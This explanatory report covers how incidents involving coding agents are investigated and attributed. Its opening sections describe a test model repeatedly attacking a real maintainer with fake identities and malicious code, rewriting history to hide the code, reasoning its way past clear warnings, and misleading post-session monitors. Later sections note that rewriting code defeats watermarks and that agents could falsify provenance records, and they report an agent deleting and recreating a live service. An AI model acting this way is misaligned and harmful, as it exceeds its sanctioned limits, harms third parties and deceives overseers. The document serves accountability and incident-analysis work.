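The transcripts show what the agent did but not what it would have done with different information. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up investigations. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from points just before important events in the original transcript. A simulator without internet access produced realistic responses to the model's commands, so the replays couldn't affect anyone.

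The method relied on compaction. When an agent session grows too long for the model to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The original summary described real people and services with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent had carried its own false assumption forward as if it were a fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

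Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 replays for each of ten models at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays.

The testers also stopped the task and asked the model about it. When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Yet when the task resumed with the same information, it attacked. Five of the six other models compared also often continued in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. An agent's answers after an incident are therefore poor evidence of how it weighed the same facts while it was working.

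When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. Most commonly, in 90% of responses, it cited the repository's `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's agent, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted character. But many people keep such files because they use coding agents, and Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for Claude in more than 21,000 projects.

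Mythos 5 made a similar mistake about pull requests that the maintainer had opened and merged within about a minute. It treated them as the work of a script running a fake project, though a person using an agent can easily produce the same pattern. It also often argued that the repository suited the theme of the exercise, but it had found the repository by searching for words related to that theme, so the match did not show that the project was fake.

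In a broader test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated party in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether these models would behave equally well outside a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training.

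### What the model believed

In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. The transcripts gave "a mixed picture". The October experiments make an innocent misunderstanding less plausible, because Mythos 5 kept attacking after receiving much clearer information. But they don't show what it believed during the original run.

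Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting the evidence in favor of the conclusion that would let it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers think training may have rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them complete tasks, but they had no access to training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

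Much of the investigation depends on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The model under investigation writes this text and may leave things out or give misleading reasons. Some records are also incomplete. In the 100-scenario test, 500 of Mythos 5's runs contained only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers analyzed its reasoning in 100 separate runs with the full text.

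The number of models that clearly attacked despite giving the right answer also depended on the question. It was three when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, and six when they asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

Anthropic has already withdrawn one conclusion of this kind. In July, it wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, after replaying parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic considered Claude's reasoning biased toward that belief. It acknowledged that it should not have made such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

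Reasoning text can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a session to look for sabotage or serious recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because they classified the attack as harmless based on Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. The commands an agent sends and the responses it receives are stronger evidence of what happened than its reasoning. An investigator can use the reasoning to form a hypothesis about why the agent acted as it did, then test it with replays.

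Outsiders can check less of the evidence in AISI's case than in the PyPI case. Anthropic published the PyPI transcript, but AISI and GitHub removed material that the agents had left online, and only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts. This protects the people the agent targeted, but outsiders have to rely mostly on the published accounts.

### How AISI and Anthropic described responsibility

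AISI accepted some responsibility, writing that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. It had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring wasn't designed to follow the test in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online.

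These choices don't fully explain the attack. AISI found similar behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, though AISI may not have tested them under identical conditions. As with the shop's courier bug, more than one thing had to go wrong. Blocking internet access would have prevented the attack, and so would using a model that refused to target strangers.

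Anthropic's first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on how to test capable agents safely. Its October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examined the model's conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling that conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also pointed out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards. Calling the model's conduct dishonest doesn't make the model answerable for the attack as a person or an organization would be.

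AISI ran the test and Anthropic developed the model, so both organizations were investigating an incident they were involved in. They shared findings but published separately. In August, AISI announced plans for an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR when the October reports appeared, so neither report could include the review's results.

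*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published that month, assesses Anthropic's work based solely on the company's internal risk report from August. It is not the planned review of AISI's incident. For the PyPI incident and the three others, Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

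## Records that link each commit to the agent session behind it

AISI's investigators could read their agent's instructions because AISI had run the agent and kept the transcripts. Most developers who come across an agent's commit have no such record, or have one but don't know which session produced the commit. In March 2026, GitHub began linking every commit by Copilot's cloud agent to its session log. Other tools record which lines an agent wrote, or sign statements about how code was produced. All of these methods record the origin of code as it is written, so nobody has to infer it later from style.

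### From the prompt to the log

Suppose Ines gives the delivery task to Copilot. The commit might look like this:

```
commit 61fe09b3
Author:     Copilot
AuthorDate: 3 September 2026, 14:02

    Free delivery from 50 euros

    Co-authored-by: Ines <ines@shop.example>
    Agent-Logs-Url: <link to the session log>
```

Someone who wants to know why orders of exactly 50 euros don't ship free can follow the link from the commit to the session log. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and check its work. Anyone with access to the repository can also read the prompts and responses. Since March, the log has included the output of any setup steps the project defined (GitHub, *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions*, 2026), so an investigator can tell whether Copilot was working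 in a broken environment.

Here the prompt would probably show whether the agent made the mistake. If Ines asked for free delivery on orders "of 50 euros or more" and the agent's code tests for more than 50, the agent got it wrong. If she asked for it on orders "over 50 euros", the agent did what she asked. The commit could be identical in both cases. The log might also show whether the agent tested an order of exactly 50 euros. It wouldn't show Oskar's later correction, which he typed himself, or why Priya approved the result.

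The link is ordinary text, so anyone could copy it into an unrelated commit. But the agent's commits have a cryptographic signature that covers the whole message, so changing the link would invalidate the signature. An investigator should therefore check for the "Verified" badge first. Companies with an enterprise account can also compare the commit with GitHub's audit log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries for actions such as opening a pull request, each with the session's identifier and the person who started it. The log goes back 180 days.

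A squash merge can break the connection if the person merging removes the link from the new commit message. An investigator would then have to find the original commits through the pull request.

### Which lines the agent wrote

A session link covers a whole commit. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records authorship line by line. Its documentation, by Git AI, rejects guessing from style and relies on agents to report their own edits:

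1. After an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, the agent's software calls Git AI.
2. Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the changed lines as the agent's. It marks changes made between the agent's edits as human.
3. When someone commits, Git AI combines these marks into a Git note, a text that Git attaches to a commit without altering the commit itself.

For the agent's two lines, the note would begin like this:

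```
delivery.py
  session_1 2-3
```

The record names the agent, the model and the human author, and links to the full session. The session is stored outside Git, whether on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or in the company's own storage.

If Oskar added his equals sign before the commit, Git AI would count line 2 as human-written, and the note would list only line 3 under the session. Changing one character reassigns the whole line, as it does with `git blame`. But Git AI can also record that a person overrode an agent's line, which keeps a record of the agent's contribution.

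Each note belongs to one commit identifier, so a rebase or squash that creates new commits would normally leave the notes behind. Git AI copies or merges them into the new commits, usually within a tenth of a second. The table compares the results with those of blame, using Git AI's published list of supported operations.

| Operation | `git blame` | Git AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reformatting | Credits whoever reformatted the code | Keeps the agent's lines |
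| Rebase on a developer's machine | Same people, new identifiers | Copies the notes |
| Squash on a developer's machine | One author for all the squashed lines | Merges the notes and keeps the lines apart |
| Squash with GitHub's merge button | One author for all the squashed lines | The same, but only with extra software on the server |
| Renaming a file with `git mv` | Follows the file | Loses the attribution |

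Git AI's *Changelog* describes many cases in which the tool fell short of these intended results. Copilot's command-line tool, Codex and Cursor each changed how they report edits, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI adapted. In repositories with about a thousand commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the server. In June, Git AI (2026) fixed squash merges and forks that had dropped notes or attached them to the wrong commits. The developers now run random sequences of Git operations to catch such errors, but the changelog doesn't show how often notes are still wrong.

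A missing note is therefore as ambiguous as a missing signature. A "human" mark can also be false. If Oskar pastes a function into his code from a chatbot in his browser, no agent reports the edit, so Git AI would count the function as his own work.

### Agent Trace hasn't become the common format

A single format for these records would help an investigator who deals with several agents. Cursor proposed one in January 2026 with *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification for recording which code came from AI and which models and conversations produced it. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* reports that Cognition, which makes Devin, and Google's Jules team helped draft it. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) noted early interest from teams and rated the specification "Assess", the consultancy's label for technologies worth exploring but not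 yet ready for a general recommendation.

After that rating, Classmethod still described Agent Trace as draft version 0.1.0, which Cursor had published in January. The specification leaves open where tools should store their records. *agent-trace CLI*, an independent program that follows the specification, puts its notes under `refs/notes/agent-trace`, while Git AI uses its own format under `refs/notes/ai`. A tool that reads only one of these places would miss the records in the other.

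In *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (July 2026), Spinellis suggests that developers list the tool, the model and each prompt and response in the commit message or in a Git note. Keeping the prompts in the repository avoids links that could break, but everyone who can read the code can also read the prompts. Spinellis suggests storing the notes under `refs/notes/ai`, which Git AI already uses for a different format. Git allows only one note per commit under each ref, so a project couldn't simply use both.

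### What investigators need to know

A record's value depends on which explanations of an incident it can rule out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three kinds. System factors come from the agent's design, such as its training or the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

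In the courier bug, an agent stopped sorting the prices although Priya's function relied on their order. The agent may never have opened her file, which would be a failure to notice. It may have read the file but missed that her function needed sorted prices, which would be a failure to understand. Or the software around the model may have cut the file off before her function, which would be a system factor. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the commit is consistent with all three. A log of what the model received could help tell them apart.

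Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. The next table compares their main recommendations with the documentation for Copilot's cloud agent and Git AI.

| Information | Copilot's session log | Git AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Included | In the linked session, if someone has kept it |
| Model's reasoning | Included | In the linked session, if the agent provides it |
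| Tool calls | Included | Links each line to the call that wrote it |
| Exact model version and settings | Not listed | Model name |
| Changes to the model or its surrounding software | Not part of the log | Not part of the note |
| Access to the same model for a replay | Not part of the log | Not part of the note |

Only the vendor can supply the last two, and it may not do so for long. Barkhordar and Thapa found that vendors sometimes withdraw models within months, so it may become impossible to replay a session even from a complete log.

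Several agents may also have contributed to one failure. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining their logs to study how a malfunction could spread from one agent to another. Tracing the courier bug would require at least the log of the session that changed the checkout and whatever record exists of Priya's original assumption, which may be only a comment.

### What a signature on the record proves

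A log or note is more convincing if nobody could have changed it unnoticed. in-toto, an open framework for software security, defines a format for signed statements. Each statement identifies its subject by a hash, a short value computed from the subject's content, and makes claims about that subject. The signature covers both the hash and the claims, so the signature check fails if someone changes a claim or attaches it to different code.

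SLSA, a set of security levels for software production, uses such statements mainly for builds, the step that turns source code into the program people install. At the higher levels, the build service states which source code it used and signs the statement with a key that the project's own build steps can't reach. Users can then detect a release built from secretly altered code and passed off as the reviewed version. The statement doesn't identify who wrote the source code.

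Several projects are trying to extend this idea to authorship. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, defines an in-toto statement that ties a commit to the model, the agent's instructions and whether a person approved the result. *agentdiff*, a small tool, signs line-level records similar to Git AI's. Another draft, *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), puts the signature in a trailer and computes it from the commit's files. The signature can't cover the commit's identifier, because adding the trailer would change that identifier.

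How much these signatures prove depends on who holds the key. Suppose Oskar wants to hide an agent's part in a commit.

| Attempt to mislead | Oskar signs on his laptop | The service that ran the agent signs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the record afterwards | Check fails | Check fails |
| Someone attaches the record to different code | Check fails | Check fails |
| Oskar falsifies the record before signing | Check passes | Oskar can't do this |
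| Oskar uses another agent and declares the code human | Check passes | The service has nothing to sign |
| The service signs a false record | Doesn't apply | Check passes |

A project could expose missing records by refusing commits without a signed statement. But it would still have to accept a person's signed declaration that they wrote the code themselves, and the signature can't show that the declaration is true.

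### Watermarks in the code itself

Someone can delete every trailer and note, but a watermark is part of the code. In a common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split all possible next tokens into two halves, called green and red. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers see ordinary code, while a detector with the key counts the green tokens. Unmarked code should be about half green, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

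```
score = (green tokens − n/2) / (√n / 2)        n = number of tokens
```

Suppose a watermarked file has 400 tokens, of which 260 (65%) are green. Its score is (260 − 200) / 10 = 6. A detector that requires a score of 4 would flag only about one unmarked file in 30,000 by chance. If someone then rewrites half of the tokens, and the new ones are green only half the time, the count falls to about 230 and the score to 3, so the detector misses the file.

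The agent's two lines in the shop's code have perhaps 16 tokens. At the same rate, about ten would be green, for a score of 1, which unmarked code often reaches by chance. Code is also harder to watermark than prose because its grammar dictates many of the tokens, and steering the model away from the right symbol would break the program.

Rewriting the code with a language model removed most of the watermarks in the spread-spectrum test, and an agent could do this in seconds. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out. Watermarks might help estimate how much code comes from a cooperating vendor's model, but even an intact one wouldn't reveal who asked for the code or what they asked for.

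### Who can delete the evidence

Session records are far more informative, provided they still exist when someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default as an example of practice in 2025. Thirty days would have been enough for AISI, whose monitoring produced an alert quickly. But bugs can take much longer to surface. AgentSZZ traced one Linux bug to a change made four years earlier.

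| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Copilot cloud session | Life of the account; users can archive it but not delete it |
| Copilot session on a developer's machine | Until the user deletes it |
| GitHub's enterprise audit log | 180 days |
| Git AI note | Until someone changes or removes it |
| Git AI session | Depends on who stores it |

The figure for cloud sessions comes from a Microsoft employee, jorgebalderas, in *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (2025). At that time, GitHub didn't retain prompts that business customers typed in a code editor. Copilot now copies local sessions to GitHub by default, unless the user or the company has turned this off. But Visual Studio Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* describes a command that permanently deletes a session both locally and from GitHub. Users can also exclude whole repositories, according to Visual Studio Code's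 *Save, sync, and query session history*.

The difference matters if Oskar asks an agent for faulty code so that the agent will be blamed for it. If he used Copilot's cloud agent, his request would remain in a log that his colleagues can read, whereas on his laptop he could delete the Copilot session and leave only the agent's code.

There are good reasons to let users delete sessions, since a transcript can contain passwords, customer data or a developer's clumsy first attempts. Git AI removes sensitive material from sessions before storing them, and its hosted service lets only the person who created a session read the raw transcript. Under that rule, an investigator would have to ask Oskar for the evidence against him. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that companies publish redacted logs and keep complete ones for investigators.

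Whether a record is independent also depends on the dispute. GitHub is a neutral record keeper if Ines and Oskar disagree about a prompt, but not if the shop accuses GitHub's Copilot of ignoring one. Git AI's position changed in September 2026, when OpenAI hired its founders to help measure the value of OpenAI's agent, Codex (Four Signals, *Same mission, bigger stage*, 2026). Outsiders can inspect how Git AI assigns lines because its code is open, but they can't inspect the sessions on its hosted service in the same way.

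An agent may be able to falsify a record. Git AI keeps its unfinished marks in a folder inside the repository, and a Git note can be rewritten without changing the commit or invalidating its signature. An agent with unrestricted command-line access on Oskar's laptop could therefore alter both. Git AI's changelog lists no such case, but the agent in AISI's test did replace a branch's history to hide malicious code. Falsifying the record would be harder for Copilot's cloud agent because GitHub keeps the log, but the reasoning in that log is still written by the model and can mislead.

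### Copies that the agent and its user can't reach

One remedy is to send a copy of the session record elsewhere while the agent is working. In July 2026, GitHub began a public preview that streams prompts, responses and tool calls to a system the customer chooses. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), the preview covers Copilot's cloud agent, its command-line tool and several code editors, but only for enterprises that manage their users' accounts. Customers can also request the data afterwards, but only for the last 48 hours, so a company that hadn't turned streaming on would usually be too late to retrieve it. GitHub trims any entry that exceeds one megabyte and marks it as incomplete.

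If the shop used this, Oskar could delete his session without affecting the shop's copy. The shop's storage administrator could still delete that copy, which would be a problem if the administrator were the suspect or a customer were suing the shop.

An append-only log can reveal such deletions. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so removing or changing an entry alters every later hash. Git's history works this way too, but AISI's agent could still replace its branch because a forger can recompute the whole chain. Detecting the forgery requires an earlier hash to compare against, so append-only logs need outside witnesses who regularly store the latest hash.

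There is good evidence that public append-only logs work for website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. In 2015, Google discovered from these logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. There is much less evidence for agent sessions. *Identity-Attributed Commits* leaves the design of its log to a later document. AISI's incident offers some support for outside records, since the first warning came from network monitoring separate from the agent's own transcript.

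Certificate logs also have an advantage over session logs. Major browsers reject certificates that don't appear in a public log, which gives issuers a reason to log them. Git accepts a commit whether or not a session log exists, so if Oskar runs an agent that isn't connected to the shop's storage, he can still commit its code, and the log will have no entry for that session.

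## The Linux kernel's rule on who answers for agent-written code

Session logs, signatures and detectors can all fail to show who wrote a change. A project can depend on them less by deciding in advance who must answer for each change. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, wrote down a rule for this in early 2026. A person must sign for every contribution and take full responsibility for it, even if an agent wrote all of it.

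It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers. They agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Within a year they had dropped the commit-message trailer they chose for disclosure but kept the accountability requirement.

### What the signer certifies

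Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by trailer to a commit. Only a person can, because the trailer certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the kernel project introduced in 2004. The signer certifies that one of these is true:

- They wrote the contribution, wholly or partly, and have the right to submit it under the project's license.
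- It builds on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable license and that they may submit in modified form.
- Another person who certified one of these statements gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

The certificate covers the right to submit the code, not whether the code works. The kernel's document adds a guarantee that it works, or something close to one, by requiring the person submitting agent-written code to review all of it, make sure it complies with the license and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Under the kernel's separate guidelines on tool-generated content, contributors should not submit anything they can't understand and defend.

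An agent isn't a person and can't certify anything, so the signer can't pass on its work under the certificate's last option. The signer has to vouch for the code themselves, even though the model may have reproduced part of somebody else's program and they usually can't check.

An agent could also type a person's name into the trailer without permission. The rule relies on the name belonging to a real person who takes responsibility for the code. An invented contributor, like the one in AISI's test, would appear to satisfy the rule until someone asked to speak to them.

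### The trailer that kernel developers gave up

The document's advice on disclosure changed twice in 2026.

| Version | Trailer for AI-assisted patches |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | `Assisted-by:` with the tool's name and model version |
| July 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| November 2026 | None |

The Linux kernel documentation originally gave `Claude:claude-3-opus` as an example for its LLM attribution trailer. In July, Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026) removed the model's name because naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. A day later, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Layton, 2026) proposed dropping the trailer altogether. In the discussion that followed, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that he wanted a signal for reviewing LLM-assisted patches and didn't care what name it used.

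The trailer was too weak a signal. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changesets in most of the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10%, carried it, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Corbet told Brauner that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before applying patches.

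On October 8, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Kroah-Hartman now supported this too, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but suggest explaining it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

A cover letter normally stays in the mailing-list archive and doesn't become part of the commits. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect. But perhaps a tenth of patches were marked, so a missing trailer was already weak evidence that AI hadn't been used. Researchers lose more than investigators do, because the marked commits gave them at least a sample of openly AI-assisted work.

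LPAR also argues that purely AI-generated code has no copyright in the United States, so adding it to the kernel without marking it would make the kernel's license unenforceable. That goes too far, since people wrote most of the kernel over three decades and the license still covers their work. But in a lawsuit over a recent file, someone might have to show which parts a person wrote, and that would be harder if the commits didn't mark the AI-generated code.

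### Fedora's policy and QEMU's ban

Fedora, a Linux distribution, also allows AI-assisted work. Under its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), the contributor is fully accountable and "is always the author". If Oskar submits 300 lines of code, he is by definition their author, even if a session log shows that an agent wrote them. He must still disclose the tool if he took a significant part of the contribution from it unchanged.

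QEMU, a program that simulates computer hardware, relies on the same certificate as the kernel, but in June 2025 its maintainers adopted a policy of declining any contribution they believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. They considered the copyright status of such content too unsettled for anyone to certify. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ended up in the code.

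Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict such contributions, but gives no count.

A ban is hard to enforce because detectors are unreliable and contributors can deny using a model, as one kernel developer noted in the July discussion of Brauner's proposal. QEMU's wording lets maintainers reject a submission they believe is generated, without proof, so they may turn away an honest contributor and accept a dishonest one. A ban can still work on people who intend to follow the rules, and it gives maintainers a quick reason to close an obviously generated submission.

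Fedora's disclosure rule has the same weakness, and contributors also have to judge what counts as a significant part. Accountability is much easier to enforce because a maintainer doesn't need to know what produced a line. The maintainer can ask why the line is there, decline the patch if the contributor can't explain it, and trust that contributor less next time.

### Whom to ask about the free deliveries

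People arguing about who is responsible often mix up several questions. Suppose the colleague who switched the shop's checkout to cents had used an agent and signed off on the result.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whether the defect would exist without the act | The switch to cents and a delivery function that expected euros both contributed |
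| Duty to explain | Who undertook to answer for the change | The colleague who signed off |
| Blame | What someone knew, controlled and should have done | Depends on whether the colleague had the time and a reason to check the delivery function |
| Legal liability | Laws and contracts | The shop probably bears the loss itself |

Under the kernel's rule, the colleague has to tell the others what the change was for, what they checked and why they thought it was safe. They would have to give the same explanation whether the agent had written every line or none, so the shop can ask for it without first finding out which lines the agent wrote. A session log would help the colleague answer, but they have to explain the change even without one.

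Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, provided an example in October 2026 when he submitted patches to relieve a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file (Slashdot, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It*, 2026). Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the initial documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. They could take these problems to Torvalds without asking which lines Claude had written. He handed further development to a colleague who knew the area.

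This was an easy test of the rule because Torvalds understands the kernel better than almost anyone, he was open about using the tool, and nobody doubted who had submitted the patches.

A project's documentation can't determine who bears the blame and liability, although the words "full responsibility" suggest that the signer accepts all of it. A signer who owes an explanation may turn out to have acted reasonably. The kernel's license also disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows, so signing isn't a promise to compensate users.

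### The moral crumple zone

The most serious objection to the rule is that the person who signs may have had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the companies behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators' errors although the automation's design had contributed.

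Something similar could easily happen in the shop if Oskar's manager expected him to merge 30 agent-written changes a day. Even ten-minute reviews would take five hours, so he would skim most of the changes and sign them all. If one then broke the checkout, the repository would show his name beside the fault but not the manager's target.

Kernel developers can reply that a contributor chooses when to submit. A pilot may have seconds to understand a failing autopilot, but a programmer can test a patch for another week or never send it. The signer also gets some help from the Linux kernel documentation, which instructs AI assistants looking for bugs to try to reproduce each nontrivial bug, check that the fix works, disclose whatever they couldn't test and never send anything themselves. This gives a conscientious person real control if the agent follows the instructions, but it helps Oskar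 much less because his manager sets the pace.

Keeping the duty to explain separate from blame would help Oskar more. If he has to answer for the change, he can truthfully say that he had ten minutes to review it and that his manager knew this. People can then question the manager. The rule creates a crumple zone only if everyone stops asking questions once they have Oskar's name.

Responsibility can then be shared according to what each party controlled:

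- The employer sets workloads, targets and access rights, and decides whether a second person must approve a change.
- The toolmaker decides when the agent asks for permission and what it records.
- The model's developer is best placed to know how the model tends to fail and to correct it.

When responsibility is shared, each party can point to another, and the affected user may never get an answer. A named signer prevents this by giving everyone a first person to ask. But the signer can't say why a model behaved as it did or whether an update changed it, so the rule works better when vendors also have a duty to answer. The kernel project can't impose that duty on companies that didn't submit the patch.

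### More patches than one person can read

The kernel's rule requires submitters to review everything an agent wrote, and the amount is growing. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports a record 19,671 commits during the period when Torvalds accepted new work for that version. At ten minutes per commit, one person would need about 82 forty-hour weeks to read them all. Many maintainers share this work, but they also have other duties.

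Along with AI, the prospect of long-term support probably contributed to the record. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, notes that developers expect version 7.4 to receive it, which gives them a reason to get their changes in. Still, Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, wrote a week after the window closed that AI-driven fixes accounted for much of the next batch. He was also encouraged that in one part of the kernel, according to its maintainer, fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports.

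One response is to have AI review the patches too. A bot called Sashiko now does this for the kernel, and Posch reports that developers run several models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This may well catch bugs that tired people miss, but it also makes it easier to sign without reading, and a signature doesn't show whether the signer studied the patch or trusted the bot. According to Slashdot's *Fedora Approves AI-Assisted Contributions*, Fedora's policy lets AI assist reviewers but not be the sole or final judge. This keeps a person in the decision but doesn't guarantee that they have read the code.

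Taken literally, the kernel's rule already bars contributors from submitting more agent-written code than they can review. Maintainers can't see how long a contributor spent reading the code, but they can refuse oversized submissions.

### Amazon, Kiro and a 13-hour interruption

An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows that much can remain in dispute even when everyone knows an agent took part. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, failed in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight. The Decoder summarizes the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

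The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one as calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never released it, so outsiders can't check either side's version against the records.

In a public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and wrote that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

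The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding tool. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Yet The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something failed only inside the company.

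The accounts of the December incident conflict less than they appear to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but didn't deny it. If the Financial Times described the agent's action correctly, the action and the permissions were both causes, because neither would have brought down the service alone. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were dangerous whoever had them, but it doesn't rule out the agent's action as a cause. Gizmodo made much the same point, noting that an agent made this error even though a person could have.

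The dispute is about blame, and the "user error" explanation puts it on the person nearest the agent. Under a rule like the kernel's, the engineer who started Kiro would have to explain what they had asked for and approved, though someone else may have configured the permissions. The Decoder also reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a company goal that 80% of developers use AI coding tools every week. An engineer who followed that goal, using the access Amazon had given them, would have a good case that Amazon shares the blame. Elish's warning therefore applies here, though there is too little public evidence to tell how much control the engineer had.

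The case also exposes a gap in the kernel's rule. A person must sign a kernel patch before it is accepted, but Kiro reportedly changed a running system directly, so nobody had to sign off first. AWS later added a sign-off step by requiring a second person's review.

### What European law adds in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

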